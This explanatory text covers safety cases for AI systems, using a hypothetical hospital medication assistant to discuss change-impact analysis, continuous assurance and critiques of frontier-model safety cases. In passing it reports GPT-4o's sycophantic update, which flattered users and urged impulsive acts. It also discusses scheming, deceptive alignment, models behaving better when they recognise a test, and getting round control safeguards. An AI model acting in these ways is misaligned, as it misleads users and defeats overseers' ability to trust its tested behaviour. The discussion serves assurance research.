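| Only approved instructions reach the model | A comparison of the complete text with the approved version; software that requires a second person's approval | Other software adds text, or somebody gets round the approval |
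| Different chips and number formats give equivalent answers | Question-by-question comparisons; token probabilities at realistic batch sizes | A new chip, compiler or format, or a new dangerous error even if the overall score stays the same |
| Repeated questions get safe answers | Dangerous questions repeated at busy and quiet times, or repeatable arithmetic | Use grows beyond the tested load, or the sampling settings change |
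| Every interface has the necessary safeguards | The same questions through each interface, judged on the screen | Staff get a new interface, or the supplier changes a safeguard |
| The hospital notices faults quickly | Daily questions to every server; random samples of real answers; staff reports | Staff miss a deliberate fault, or the checks stop running |
| Staff can stop the assistant and work without it | Timed shutdown and fallback drills, including at night | A screen keeps giving answers, or nurses cannot find a dose in time |

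## Keeping the case valid when a stage changes

The hospital's tables of claims list the events that would invalidate each piece of evidence. These events will be common, because guidelines change, suppliers retire old models and engineers move software to cheaper hardware. Repeating every test after every change would take nearly all of the pharmacists' time, but if the hospital repeated none, its safety case would soon describe an assistant that is no longer in use.

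### Following the links from a change

Change-impact analysis works out which evidence a change cancels. It needs a record, for each test result, of the exact version of everything the result depends on. For the hospital's search test, the record could look like this:

```
RESULT R2    For 95% of test questions, the search delivers
             every passage the answer needs.
  RESTS ON   document collection   version 12
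             index                 version 12
             search software       version 4
             test questions        version 3
  SUPPORTS   The claim that the search finds every passage
             the answer needs.
```

When the hospital changes something, the analysis takes three steps:

1. A program finds every result that rests on the old version and marks it as out of date.
2. The program follows the links upwards and marks the claims above those results as unsupported.
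3. Staff or software repeat the out-of-date checks, starting at the bottom. If a check gives the same result as before, the claims above it regain their support without further tests.

*Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a tool that does this for automated driving systems. Test results rarely repeat exactly, though, so the hospital needs a rule, written beforehand, for whether a fall in the search rate from 95.4% to 95.1% counts as a change.

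A program can sometimes check whether a safety case still holds after a change, without a new test. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera to detect obstacles. Part of the vehicle's safety case is that stopping for a nonexistent obstacle is a nuisance but not a danger, because the vehicle behind keeps its distance. The paper expresses this argument as a logical formula whose main condition is $d \ge b$, where $d$ is the gap between the vehicles and $b$ is the distance the one behind needs to stop.

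Suppose the vehicles stay 3 metres apart and brake at 1 m/s². At 2 m/s, the stopping distance is $v^2/2a = 2$ metres, so the condition holds. If another factory runs the same vehicles at 3 m/s, they need 4.5 metres to stop and the condition fails, even though the camera and the model are the same. Cheng and colleagues also attach tags such as "braking distance" to each formula, so that a database query can find the evidence a change might affect.

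They distinguish three grades of change. In the easiest, all the evidence remains valid and engineers only update the stored values, perhaps repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. In the next, engineers have to restore the evidence, for example by collecting more data. In the hardest, the argument no longer fits and people have to rewrite it. The hospital would face this if it let the model decide when and how often to search, because its four contracts assume a fixed chain of steps.

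Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but did not measure how many affected claims a query misses. That number matters because a program can follow only recorded links. False alarms are less dangerous but take up time. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) notes that one existing method relies on manual inspection to remove them.

Evidence can also expire when nothing in the pipeline has changed. If a medicines regulator lowers a maximum dose, a hospital document that gives the old maximum becomes wrong, even though its hash stays the same. The analysis therefore needs starting points outside the pipeline. Cheng and colleagues suggest incident reports, new regulations and alerts from monitors. *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Steidl, Felderer and Ramler, 2023), based on a review of 151 sources and interviews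 with nine practitioners, also lists schedules. For the hospital, these would include each document's review date.

### Three changes to the hospital's assistant

Suppose the hospital has 3,000 test questions and wants to add 50 documents, replace the supplier's model, and move from a 16-bit to a 4-bit number format. The table shows each change separately.

| Evidence | 50 new documents | New supplier model | New number format |
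|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists' checks of documents | Check the new ones and remove any they replace | Keep | Keep |
| Search tests | Repeat all | Keep, unless the model rewrites the questions before the search | Keep, unless the search uses the new format too |
| Tests of whether answers follow the passages | Repeat where the passages changed; add new questions | Repeat all | Judge the answers that differ |
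| Tests of refusals | Repeat with the new collection | Repeat all | Repeat all |
| Safety tests before and after fine-tuning | Keep | Repeat all | Keep for the 16-bit model only |
| Approved configuration code | Replace | Replace | Replace |

The new documents compete with the old ones for places in the prompt, even though the old documents haven't changed. A passage about a similar antibiotic could push the kidney warning from fifth place to sixth, so the model would never receive it. The hospital therefore has to repeat the search test on all 3,000 questions, which a program can do.

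The same program can limit the work that follows. If 240 questions now receive different passages, pharmacists have to judge only those 240 answers. At two minutes each, that takes 8 hours instead of 100. The other 2,760 results are still valid, because the model gets exactly the same input as before. The pharmacists also have to write questions about the new documents, which the old test set does not cover.

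A new model from the supplier invalidates far more of the evidence. The hospital has to repeat its fine-tuning and then judge all 3,000 answers, which takes the full 100 hours. The document checks and the pharmacists' model answers remain valid.

When the number format changes, pharmacists judge only the answers that differ from the 16-bit version's. Judging 900 such answers would take 30 hours. Engineers should also check whether the search uses its own model to represent meaning as numbers. If they compress that model without rebuilding the index, the numbers for new questions will come from the compressed model, while those for old passages will still come from the original.

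Whenever engineers adjust the assistant because it failed a test question, that question becomes part of the development process and is no longer independent evidence. The pharmacists therefore need to keep writing new questions.

### When changes interact

Checking each change by itself is not enough. Borg (2021), in *Agility in Software 2.0*, cites a principle from Google researchers, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". *Automating the ML Pipeline* notes that stages can affect each other even when the interfaces between them are stable.

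Suppose the hospital's engineers test each of the three changes separately on the old assistant, and all three pass. Of the $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations of old and new parts, the tests cover the old assistant and the three versions with one change each, but not the version with all three, which nurses will get. The engineers can test that version directly in about 100 hours. Or they can add the changes one on top of another and test after each, which takes about $8 + 100 + 30 = 138$ hours but makes it much easier to find the cause of a failure.

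OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

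OpenAI had also evaluated the combined model before release. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. The user trial was poor evidence on this point, since people often like an answer because it agrees with them.

The company completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

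Change-impact analysis would not have prevented this, because none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so there was no result for a program to mark as out of date. OpenAI has since added such tests and promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and the other measurements look good. The hospital could adopt a similar rule, letting a pharmacist who thinks the new answers sound wrong delay a release until somebody has investigated.

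### Building the checks into the pipeline

Keeping all these records by hand would be slow and unreliable. Software engineers who practice infrastructure as code describe servers and settings in files, so they can track every version and rebuild a server automatically. In the *IEEE Software* column *Pipeline Infrastructure Required to Meet the Requirements on AI*, Borg (2023) discusses the similar infrastructure that companies need to meet regulatory requirements on trustworthy AI.

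In his 2021 paper, Borg, who also led the work on SMIRK's safety case, describes this infrastructure with metaphors from construction. Requirements and verification support the system from either side, like buttresses. Automated pipelines for data, training and deployment run through it like rebars, the steel bars inside concrete. Engineers can add a check to a pipeline as another segment, which then runs every time the pipeline does. In the hospital, one segment could block the installation of a new index until the search has passed its test, much like the Composable Assurance Framework's gate.

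Borg also explains that data scientists' usual tools make this difficult. Many work in notebooks, where they can run pieces of code in any order, so it is hard to trace how they got a result, and a second run may give a different one. If the hospital's model came from such a notebook, nobody could be sure which examples and settings it depends on. Borg presents the metaphors as a position and a research plan, so they do not show that such pipelines reduce failures.

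Siemens researchers have worked out a more detailed process for driverless trains. Railway companies usually update safety-critical software only every few months or years, because reassessment takes so long. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, expect trained models to need updates much more often, for example when a monitor finds unusual behaviour, the surroundings change or a new law requires further tests. (MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the practice of developing and running models through automated pipelines.)

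The process joins three cycles of work. System engineering has nine stages, from describing the operating conditions to running the train. The data and machine-learning cycle has four stages and delivers a verified model. Safety assurance has six stages, including hazard analysis, the safety case and an independent assessment. Each test stage supplies evidence for the safety case, and the next round begins with data from the running train.

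The researchers test the model alone, then the complete software in simulation, then the software on its real hardware, and then on a track. The track tests begin in "shadow mode", in which the new software does not yet control the train. The hospital could similarly have a new version answer real questions in the background while nurses see only the old version's answers. This would show how the new version handles real questions, but not how nurses react to its answers.

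Zeller and colleagues are open about the steps that resist automation:

| Step | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Defining the system's architecture | Automation is not possible |
| Analysing failures and weaknesses | Full automation without safety experts is hardly possible |
| Identifying hazards and rating their risks | It is unclear whether automation is possible |
| Adapting the safety case when operating conditions or data change | No method yet |
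| Reusing earlier results to assess a changed system | No method yet |
| Choosing measures for testing and monitoring the model | The right measures are unknown |

The most important gap here is the lack of methods for adapting the safety case and reusing results. Without them, every update could require a full reassessment. The paper outlines the process and leaves building and evaluating the pipeline as the next step.

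### From an alert to new evidence

A systematic review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), suggests that few organisations use monitoring to keep their safety evidence up to date. It covers 44 studies, 29 of them selected from 2,590 database records and the rest from citations and recent conferences. The review found many tools that detect problems, keep records or enforce rules in one part of a model's life, but they rarely connect monitoring with the model's history, the people responsible and the evidence for compliance. Two of the studies, on railways and aviation, link monitoring to certification so that a change in operation can trigger new evidence and a new safety evaluation.

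The choice of the 44 studies was partly a matter of judgement. When two researchers screened the full texts, their agreement score was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the disputes by discussion, but another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

The review also gives reasons why monitoring does not feed back into the safety case. One study it covers, of 53,925 open-source projects, found that developers adopted simple tools for tracking experiments far more than tools for monitoring changes after release. Another found that badly tuned monitors produce so many alerts that some teams ignore them or switch them off. Teams that do read an alert can use it to renew evidence only if somebody knows which claim it concerns and what to do next.

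Nirujan and colleagues add that teams must check the tools they use for checking. If the hospital used a language model to mark answers and the supplier updated it, the scores could change while the assistant stayed the same. The record for each result should therefore include the version of the checking tool.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A dynamic safety case is one that its owners keep revising with new evidence while the system runs. The idea predates current language models. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) reports a trial with an online education service that had no regulator to satisfy. The people involved checked one another's claims and evidence throughout the service's life, including during recovery from failures. The revisions led to a lot of discussion about risk, but the paper cautions against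 drawing firm conclusions from one case.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes labelling some claims during design, either because their evidence will come later or because they need monitoring. After an update or a persistent alert, engineers start with the labelled claims. Software repeats the checks that need few resources, and people review the highest-stakes claims.

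Lee and colleagues propose a similar pattern for AI systems whose models, data and tools keep changing, including frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). They link claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with alert thresholds. Every result carries a date and a link to earlier versions, and the case also covers how the developer returns to a previous version. New tools matter as much as new training. For example, evidence that a model cannot carry out a certain cyberattack might no longer hold once the developer gives the model access to better programs.

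The pattern includes claims that a new version is as safe as the last one. Such comparisons allow a slow decline. If the hospital accepted any update that was at most half a percentage point worse than the version before, ten updates could lower the assistant's success rate from 90.2% to 85.2% without failing any comparison. Each version therefore also has to meet a fixed limit.

### Changes approved in advance

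Regulators have to decide which updates need a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

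The hospital could use the same idea for its own approvals, whatever its regulator requires:

| Planned change | Required tests | When the plan no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 documents a month on medicines that the assistant already covers | Two-pharmacist check, full search test and review of every answer whose passages changed | A document covers a new group of medicines, or the search rate falls below 95% |
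| A move to a 4-bit format with a named compression method | Comparison of all 3,000 answers and repeated refusal tests | Pharmacists find a new dangerous error |

A new supplier model would be a poor candidate for such a plan, because the hospital cannot describe in advance how the model's behaviour will differ.

Approving changes in advance saves time but relies on tests chosen before anyone has seen the change. If OpenAI had written a plan around its usual release tests, the GPT-4o update might well have satisfied it. A plan should therefore let staff stop a planned change for reasons the plan doesn't cover. It should also limit how much small changes can add up before the whole case needs a new review.

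### What people still have to decide

Software can find out-of-date results, repeat many tests and block a release, but it cannot decide which harms the tests should cover or weigh one harm against another. Suppose a new model gives 12 fewer wrong doses per 1,000 answers than the old one but leaves out two more kidney warnings. Whether that is an improvement depends on how wrong the doses were, which patients would have missed the warning and whether a nurse would have noticed. Pharmacists and doctors have to make that judgement, and the safety case should record who made it and why.

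People's attention is limited too. Nirujan and colleagues call for selective human oversight, because constant expert review is expensive and reviewers may disagree about what counts as correct. They leave open when to involve a person, whom to ask and how to settle disagreements. The hospital could start by requiring a named pharmacist to approve any change that affects doses or warnings, and letting its engineers decide on changes to the screen's colour.

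Waiting for better evidence also has risks. If a guideline lowers a dose today and retesting takes two weeks, the hospital can leave the assistant showing the old dose, run a version that the pharmacists have only partly tested, or block questions about that medicine and send nurses to the guideline itself. Blocking questions is probably the safest choice for one medicine, but it may not be for fifty, and somebody with authority over the ward has to decide.

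## Reviews and criticism of safety cases

If the hospital supported every claim in its tables and renewed the evidence after each change, a reviewer would have better reasons to trust the assistant than after one large test, but it is hard to say how much better. Researchers disagree about what a safety case for a general-purpose model should cover, and critics question whether safety cases of any kind prevent accidents.

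### Arguments about what a model can do

Since 2024, researchers have proposed frontier-model safety cases that focus on catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four main types of argument. The table adds examples of useful evidence for each type and of what would undermine it.

| Argument | Claim | Useful evidence | What would undermine it |
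|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards | Tests in which experts try to draw out dangerous abilities | A new tool or prompt reveals an ability that the testers missed |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model from causing one | Simulated attacks on monitors and access limits | Somebody finds a way round the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but will not | Tests of its behaviour in realistic situations | The model behaves better when it recognises a test |
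| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | A record of the advisers' earlier judgements | The advisers share the model's faults |

A developer can use an inability argument only until its models gain the dangerous ability, so as models improve, developers have to move towards the arguments in the later rows, where good evidence is harder to get. Clymer and colleagues list sixteen building blocks for safety cases and rate each on how soon developers could use it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. Monitoring and checking a model's written reasoning are among the highest rated.

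The hospital starts from harms on its wards and works back to what the model must do, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model starts from what the model can do and asks who could misuse it, often before anyone has decided which products will contain it.

### York's argument for the whole system

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, object that this work neglects the more immediate harms that arise when companies build general-purpose models into products and services. Their BIG argument joins four parts, which the hospital could fill in like this:

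| Part | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Logging every question helps staff find faults but exposes details about patients, and the people affected accept the compromise |
| System safety | Nurses notice bad answers and can find a dose without the assistant |
| Model for a specific purpose | The fine-tuned model copies doses and warnings correctly |
| General-purpose model | The supplier's model will not help somebody make a weapon |

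SACE supplies the patterns for the second part, and AMLAS supplies those for the third. Habli and colleagues want the parts to influence one another. In their example, a model recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors identify a hazard, which is that the model might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's is already high. Engineers then penalise the model for this during training. If the doctors and engineers wrote separate cases, a reviewer might never learn that the penalty exists because of that hazard.

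Habli and colleagues also argue, more controversially, that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. A model that could help a non-expert develop a biological weapon would lead to harm only if some non-expert wanted one and could get the materials. On this view, a claim about a dangerous capability is partly a claim about society, and the safety case should set out both parts.

### What only the developer can argue

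Supporters of model-centred cases can reasonably reply that a danger too rare to matter much in one deployment can still matter across all of a developer's requests. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every ten million requests. A hospital with 500 questions a day would expect one such answer in about 55 years. Since its users are nurses, its own case could reasonably cover the danger only briefly. A developer that handles a billion requests a day would expect 100 such answers daily, some of them to people who sought dangerous help on purpose.

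Developers also do not control every use of their models. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the company's filters and instructions, and the company cannot withdraw it. A control argument that relies on those filters then fails, but an inability argument could still hold. The dangerous capability then matters in any product that uses the model, and no buyer has the expertise or access to test for it properly.

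This reply shows that developers need to argue about capabilities, but not that such an argument is enough. The retrieval experiments gave one reason a supplier's result cannot replace the hospital's own test. A contract could sensibly require the supplier to state the conditions under which the model lacks certain abilities or its safeguards contain them, and the hospital to show that it meets those conditions. The BIG argument includes a part for general-purpose models, so the two sides disagree more about how much else a safety case needs than about whether to make the capability argument.

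### The IASEAI critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) presented a more detailed critique, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They point out that the leading proposals justify safety cases for frontier models by citing their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers leave out the methods those industries use, that record no longer supports their safety cases.

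The main criticism is that safety cases cover too little of a system's life. Feakins and colleagues argue that most frontier safety cases justify a release by tests of the finished model in which the developer found nothing dangerous enough to stop it. Aerospace engineers base their argument that an aircraft is safe on the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. A frontier safety case should likewise cover decisions made before training, such as whether to filter dangerous material out of the data, and continue until the developer retires the model.

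Their worked example in GSN covers two hazards: the model helping somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, it sets out claims about controls during development, at release and afterwards. This structure makes gaps easy to see, but much of the evidence consists of placeholders, such as an "X%" fall in harmful outputs, and the example does not specify how large X must be. Even a large fall can leave many failures. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A model that still schemed in 1% of a million tasks would do so 10,000 times. Pai's airport sign detector had a tolerable failure rate to work back from, but nobody has agreed on one for these hazards.

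Some of the other complaints are weaker. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case about cyberattacks because it connects a claim directly to evidence, with no argument between them. Their own diagram also connects its lowest claims directly to evidence, which GSN permits. A missing explanation can be a fault in either notation, but a reviewer has to read the claim and the evidence to tell whether it is.

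They also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because the stages affect one another. This is a fair concern about any case divided by pipeline stage, but the hospital can address it with contracts between the stages and tests of the complete assistant.

Habli co-wrote both the critique and the BIG argument, so they are not independent endorsements of the whole-system approach.

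The 2026 templates by Lee and colleagues are more practical. Lee and colleagues sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven families, and arrange them into patterns for problems that recur with AI. The types can overlap, and developers can use them for claims about a capability or a product. In one pattern, for tasks with no agreed right answer, the developer argues that any risk the AI system adds to the existing process is acceptable. The case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

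The hospital could use this pattern to compare its assistant with nurses who look up doses by hand. But the comparison is only as good as its baseline, and Lee and colleagues note that many of the processes that AI systems replace have never had formal certification. If nurses working by hand get 3 doses in 1,000 wrong, an assistant that gets 2 wrong would pass the comparison but still exceed the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000.

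### Looking for support instead of doubt

The people who write a safety case usually want approval for the system, so they may collect only reasons to believe it is safe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise.

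Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a similar worry about frontier models. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is true of a good safety case, but the people who wrote the one for the Nimrod aircraft also thought they were doing it properly.

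A more concrete remedy is to make authors record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the reasoning that connects them. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as three wrong doses that a pharmacist found in last week's answers. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, as when a reviewer discovers that the developers wrote the test questions. Assurance 2.0 requires authors to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

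This works only if somebody looks hard for defeaters. The SMIRK safety case reports figures that count against its claim about pedestrians' appearance, but still concludes that the component met all its requirements. The hospital should therefore pay reviewers from outside the project to look for defeaters, and should not let the person who made a claim decide alone that a defeater has been answered.

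Even experts disagree about the quality of defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed defeaters that a language model had written for two industrial cases, one about a car's cruise control and the other about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored how clearly each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.02, slightly worse than chance, to 0.44 out of 1.

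The lowest figure overstates the experts' disagreement. They gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), but because both gave mostly top marks, chance alone would have produced 57% agreement. Still, one expert's approval did little to predict the other's, so a single reviewer offers little protection.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the scores, using defeaters on which the experts had agreed, and it achieved an average F1 score of 0.84. (F1 combines the share of correct cases a method finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) This result is little evidence of how well the software would score the disputed defeaters, where the hospital would most want help, and even a clearly written defeater can be false.

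### Why nobody can prove that the list is complete

The hospital's first tree assumed that its list of hazards was complete. Testing cannot confirm this, because people can only test for hazards they have thought of. The same problem affects every division into subclaims, including the division into data, training, retrieval and serving.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, try to make the division more systematic. They split the development of a self-driving car into requirements, testing and use after release, and divide each phase into steps. They examine every step under six headings from manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. For the hospital, "people" might cover tired nurses, and "materials" might cover outdated guidelines.

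Chen and colleagues say the aim is a complete set of safety arguments. Their grid makes a team less likely to forget a whole subject, but it can't ensure that the team puts the right content in each box. Some hazards also arise only when factors from several boxes combine, such as when a new nurse uses a slow computer during an emergency.

The hospital can at least estimate how much it has missed. Suppose two teams list hazards separately. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total would be about

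$$\frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25.$$

Together the teams found $20 + 15 - 12 = 23$, which suggests that about two are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The hospital could reduce this problem by asking a night nurse and a patient to make one of the lists.

### What a single confidence figure can hide

Some researchers want to calculate a single figure for confidence in a whole safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, examined methods for doing this. They found that supporters usually justified a method with an example that gave a plausible result, rather than with a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. They then used other examples to show that the methods could give implausible results. They concluded that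 the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

Averaging confidence across the claims in a safety case can be misleading. Suppose the hospital is 99% confident in each of nine claims but has no evidence for the tenth, that the search finds the kidney warning. The average confidence is 89%, even though the assistant may never deliver the warning. Multiplying the confidences would give zero here, but multiplication can also mislead, for example when several claims rest on the same faulty test. Neither method lowers the result for a hazard that the safety case omits.

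Assurance 2.0 also uses numbers, but it first tests whether the argument survives attempts to defeat it. Each step from subclaims to a claim needs a side claim that explains why the step is valid. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning no credible new information would overturn the judgement. A high score for the other claims therefore cannot make up for an unanswered defeater.

The method also draws on confirmation theory, which measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. One such measure compares how likely a test result is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false:

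$$\frac{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{safe})}{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{unsafe})}.$$

If a safe assistant would pass an easy test 99% of the time and an unsafe one 90%, the ratio of those probabilities is 1.1. After a pass, a reviewer who started with 50% confidence that the assistant is safe should rise only to about 52%. If a safe assistant would pass a harder test 90% of the time and an unsafe one only 5%, the ratio is 18, and a pass should raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to about 95%. Calculating the ratio helps the hospital avoid relying on tests that an unsafe assistant would probably pass too, even when it can only guess the probabilities.

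The hospital cannot show that it has reached the ideal of indefeasible confidence, because nobody knows what new information will turn up. Chen and colleagues also report that Assurance 2.0 still has practical problems with measuring confidence, managing the remaining doubts and preventing confirmation bias. The hospital would do better to publish its measured rates beside a list of open doubts than to combine everything into one figure.

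### Little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents

Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that organisations adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. British industries typically introduced safety cases after a disaster, when they were also changing their equipment, training and regulators, so it is hard to tell how much safety cases contributed to any later fall in accidents.

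A controlled trial of safety cases would be enormous. Suppose each plant has a serious accident once in 1,000 years of operation on average, and safety cases halve that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to expect about 47 accidents in the group without safety cases, which would take 47,000 years of operation. With 200 plants in each group, the trial would last about 235 years.

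Supporters can fairly reply that a trial of any other method for preventing rare accidents would face the same difficulty. That is a fair reason for the lack of accident statistics, but researchers could still run smaller experiments. They could give two groups of reviewers the same system with 20 hidden faults, and give only one group a structured safety case. If that group found no more faults in the same time, or trusted the system more without finding more faults, that would be a serious point against safety cases. Researchers could also compare a case divided by pipeline stage with one that treats the system as a whole.

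### Language models that write safety cases

A long safety case can take months to write, so researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. These studies often measure something easier to assess than whether the argument is sound, as with the GPT-4o case for Baidu Apollo.

Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared 217 assurance cases written by GPT-4o with seven written by people for the same kinds of system. They paired statements in the human-written cases with the most similar statements in the GPT-4o cases. They found matches for 99% of the human-written statements in one collection and 75% in the other, and interpret this as GPT-4o recovering most of the content.

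However, the pairing as defined has no minimum similarity, so a machine-written case with enough statements would score 100% even if those statements were about something else. The machine-written cases were longer on average than the human ones in the collection that scored 99%, and shorter in the other. The scores may therefore reflect little more than length.

The links between statements matched poorly, with F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.50. This would be a serious fault, because a claim linked to the wrong evidence is unsupported. But the original machine-written cases had no links, and the researchers had GPT-4o add them later, which may have caused some of the errors.

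Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained software to tell machine-written safety cases from human-written ones. The best versions correctly classified 70 of the 72 cases in the test set (about 97%). Always guessing "machine" would have scored 85%, because 61 of the 72 were machine-written. Most of the human-written cases in the full collection also came from one drone project with its own format, so the software may partly have learned to recognise that format.

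A model can find evidence better if it can search the project's files. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, gave an open model this ability and had it write 70 security cases for a wildfire detector. The cases were meant to help a small company comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products. Of the 356 items of evidence, 307 (86.2%) cited a source.

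Ikhwantri and colleagues note that this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. The traceability also needs checking, because the citations named 42 different sources but only 22 of the names had a file extension, so a reviewer might struggle to find the others. The researchers treat the 49 items without a source as a sign of gaps in the company's documents, but the search could also have missed the sources, or the model could have invented the items.

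A second model then checked whether the statements supported one another, and was right 88% of the time on an outside auditor's records. The test had at most 30 pairs of statements, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The product's owner gave the model's highlighted words an average rating of 3.06 out of 5 for how well they explained its decisions.

Making safety cases easier to write also makes paper safety easier to produce. A company could produce hundreds of pages that look thorough, and reviewers would have to find the weak claim among them. If a model writes the hospital's case, the staff may never work out for themselves how the assistant could hurt a patient, even though Lord Cullen thought the main purpose of a safety case was to assure the operators themselves that their operations are safe.

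### Language models that review safety cases

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four human-written safety cases. The models judged each case on four criteria, including whether it used the notation correctly and whether the argument could withstand criticism. The researchers used three kinds of prompt and ran each five times, which produced 960 reviews.

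The models gave the cases average marks between 2.5 and 3.75, where 1 means entirely correct and 5 entirely incorrect. They hardly agreed on individual cases, with agreement scores between −0.16 and 0.15, close to what chance would produce. Averaging the marks of several models would therefore give the hospital a stable number, but one that is weak evidence of whether a case is correct.

One of the researchers then rated all the reviews on the same scale, with 1 as the best mark. Detailed instructions and an example of a good review improved the ratings considerably. DeepSeek-R1 did best, improving from 2.92 with a basic prompt to 1.95 with both additions. The reviews were still weak on usefulness, because they often included complaints about documents that the case cited but the models had not been given.

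The models also made more basic errors. They sometimes referred to parts of a case that did not exist, and they did not reliably notice claims marked as undeveloped. In a safety case for an infusion pump, two different claims had the label G3, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence when only one did. The models usually found at least half of the duplicated labels, and GPT-4.1 found all of them in one review.

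These four models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. The evaluation method is a more lasting problem. A high rating means that one person found a review clear, accurate and helpful, but it does not show how many faults the model missed.

The hospital could measure this by planting 20 faults in a copy of its safety case, such as a claim linked to the wrong test or a result from an old version of the assistant. If a model found all 20, the hospital could be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of faults like these, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. The hospital should give its human reviewers the same test, and count the false alarms too. It should also not rely on the assistant's own model as the reviewer, because a model that overlooks a missing kidney warning in an answer may also overlook it in the safety case.
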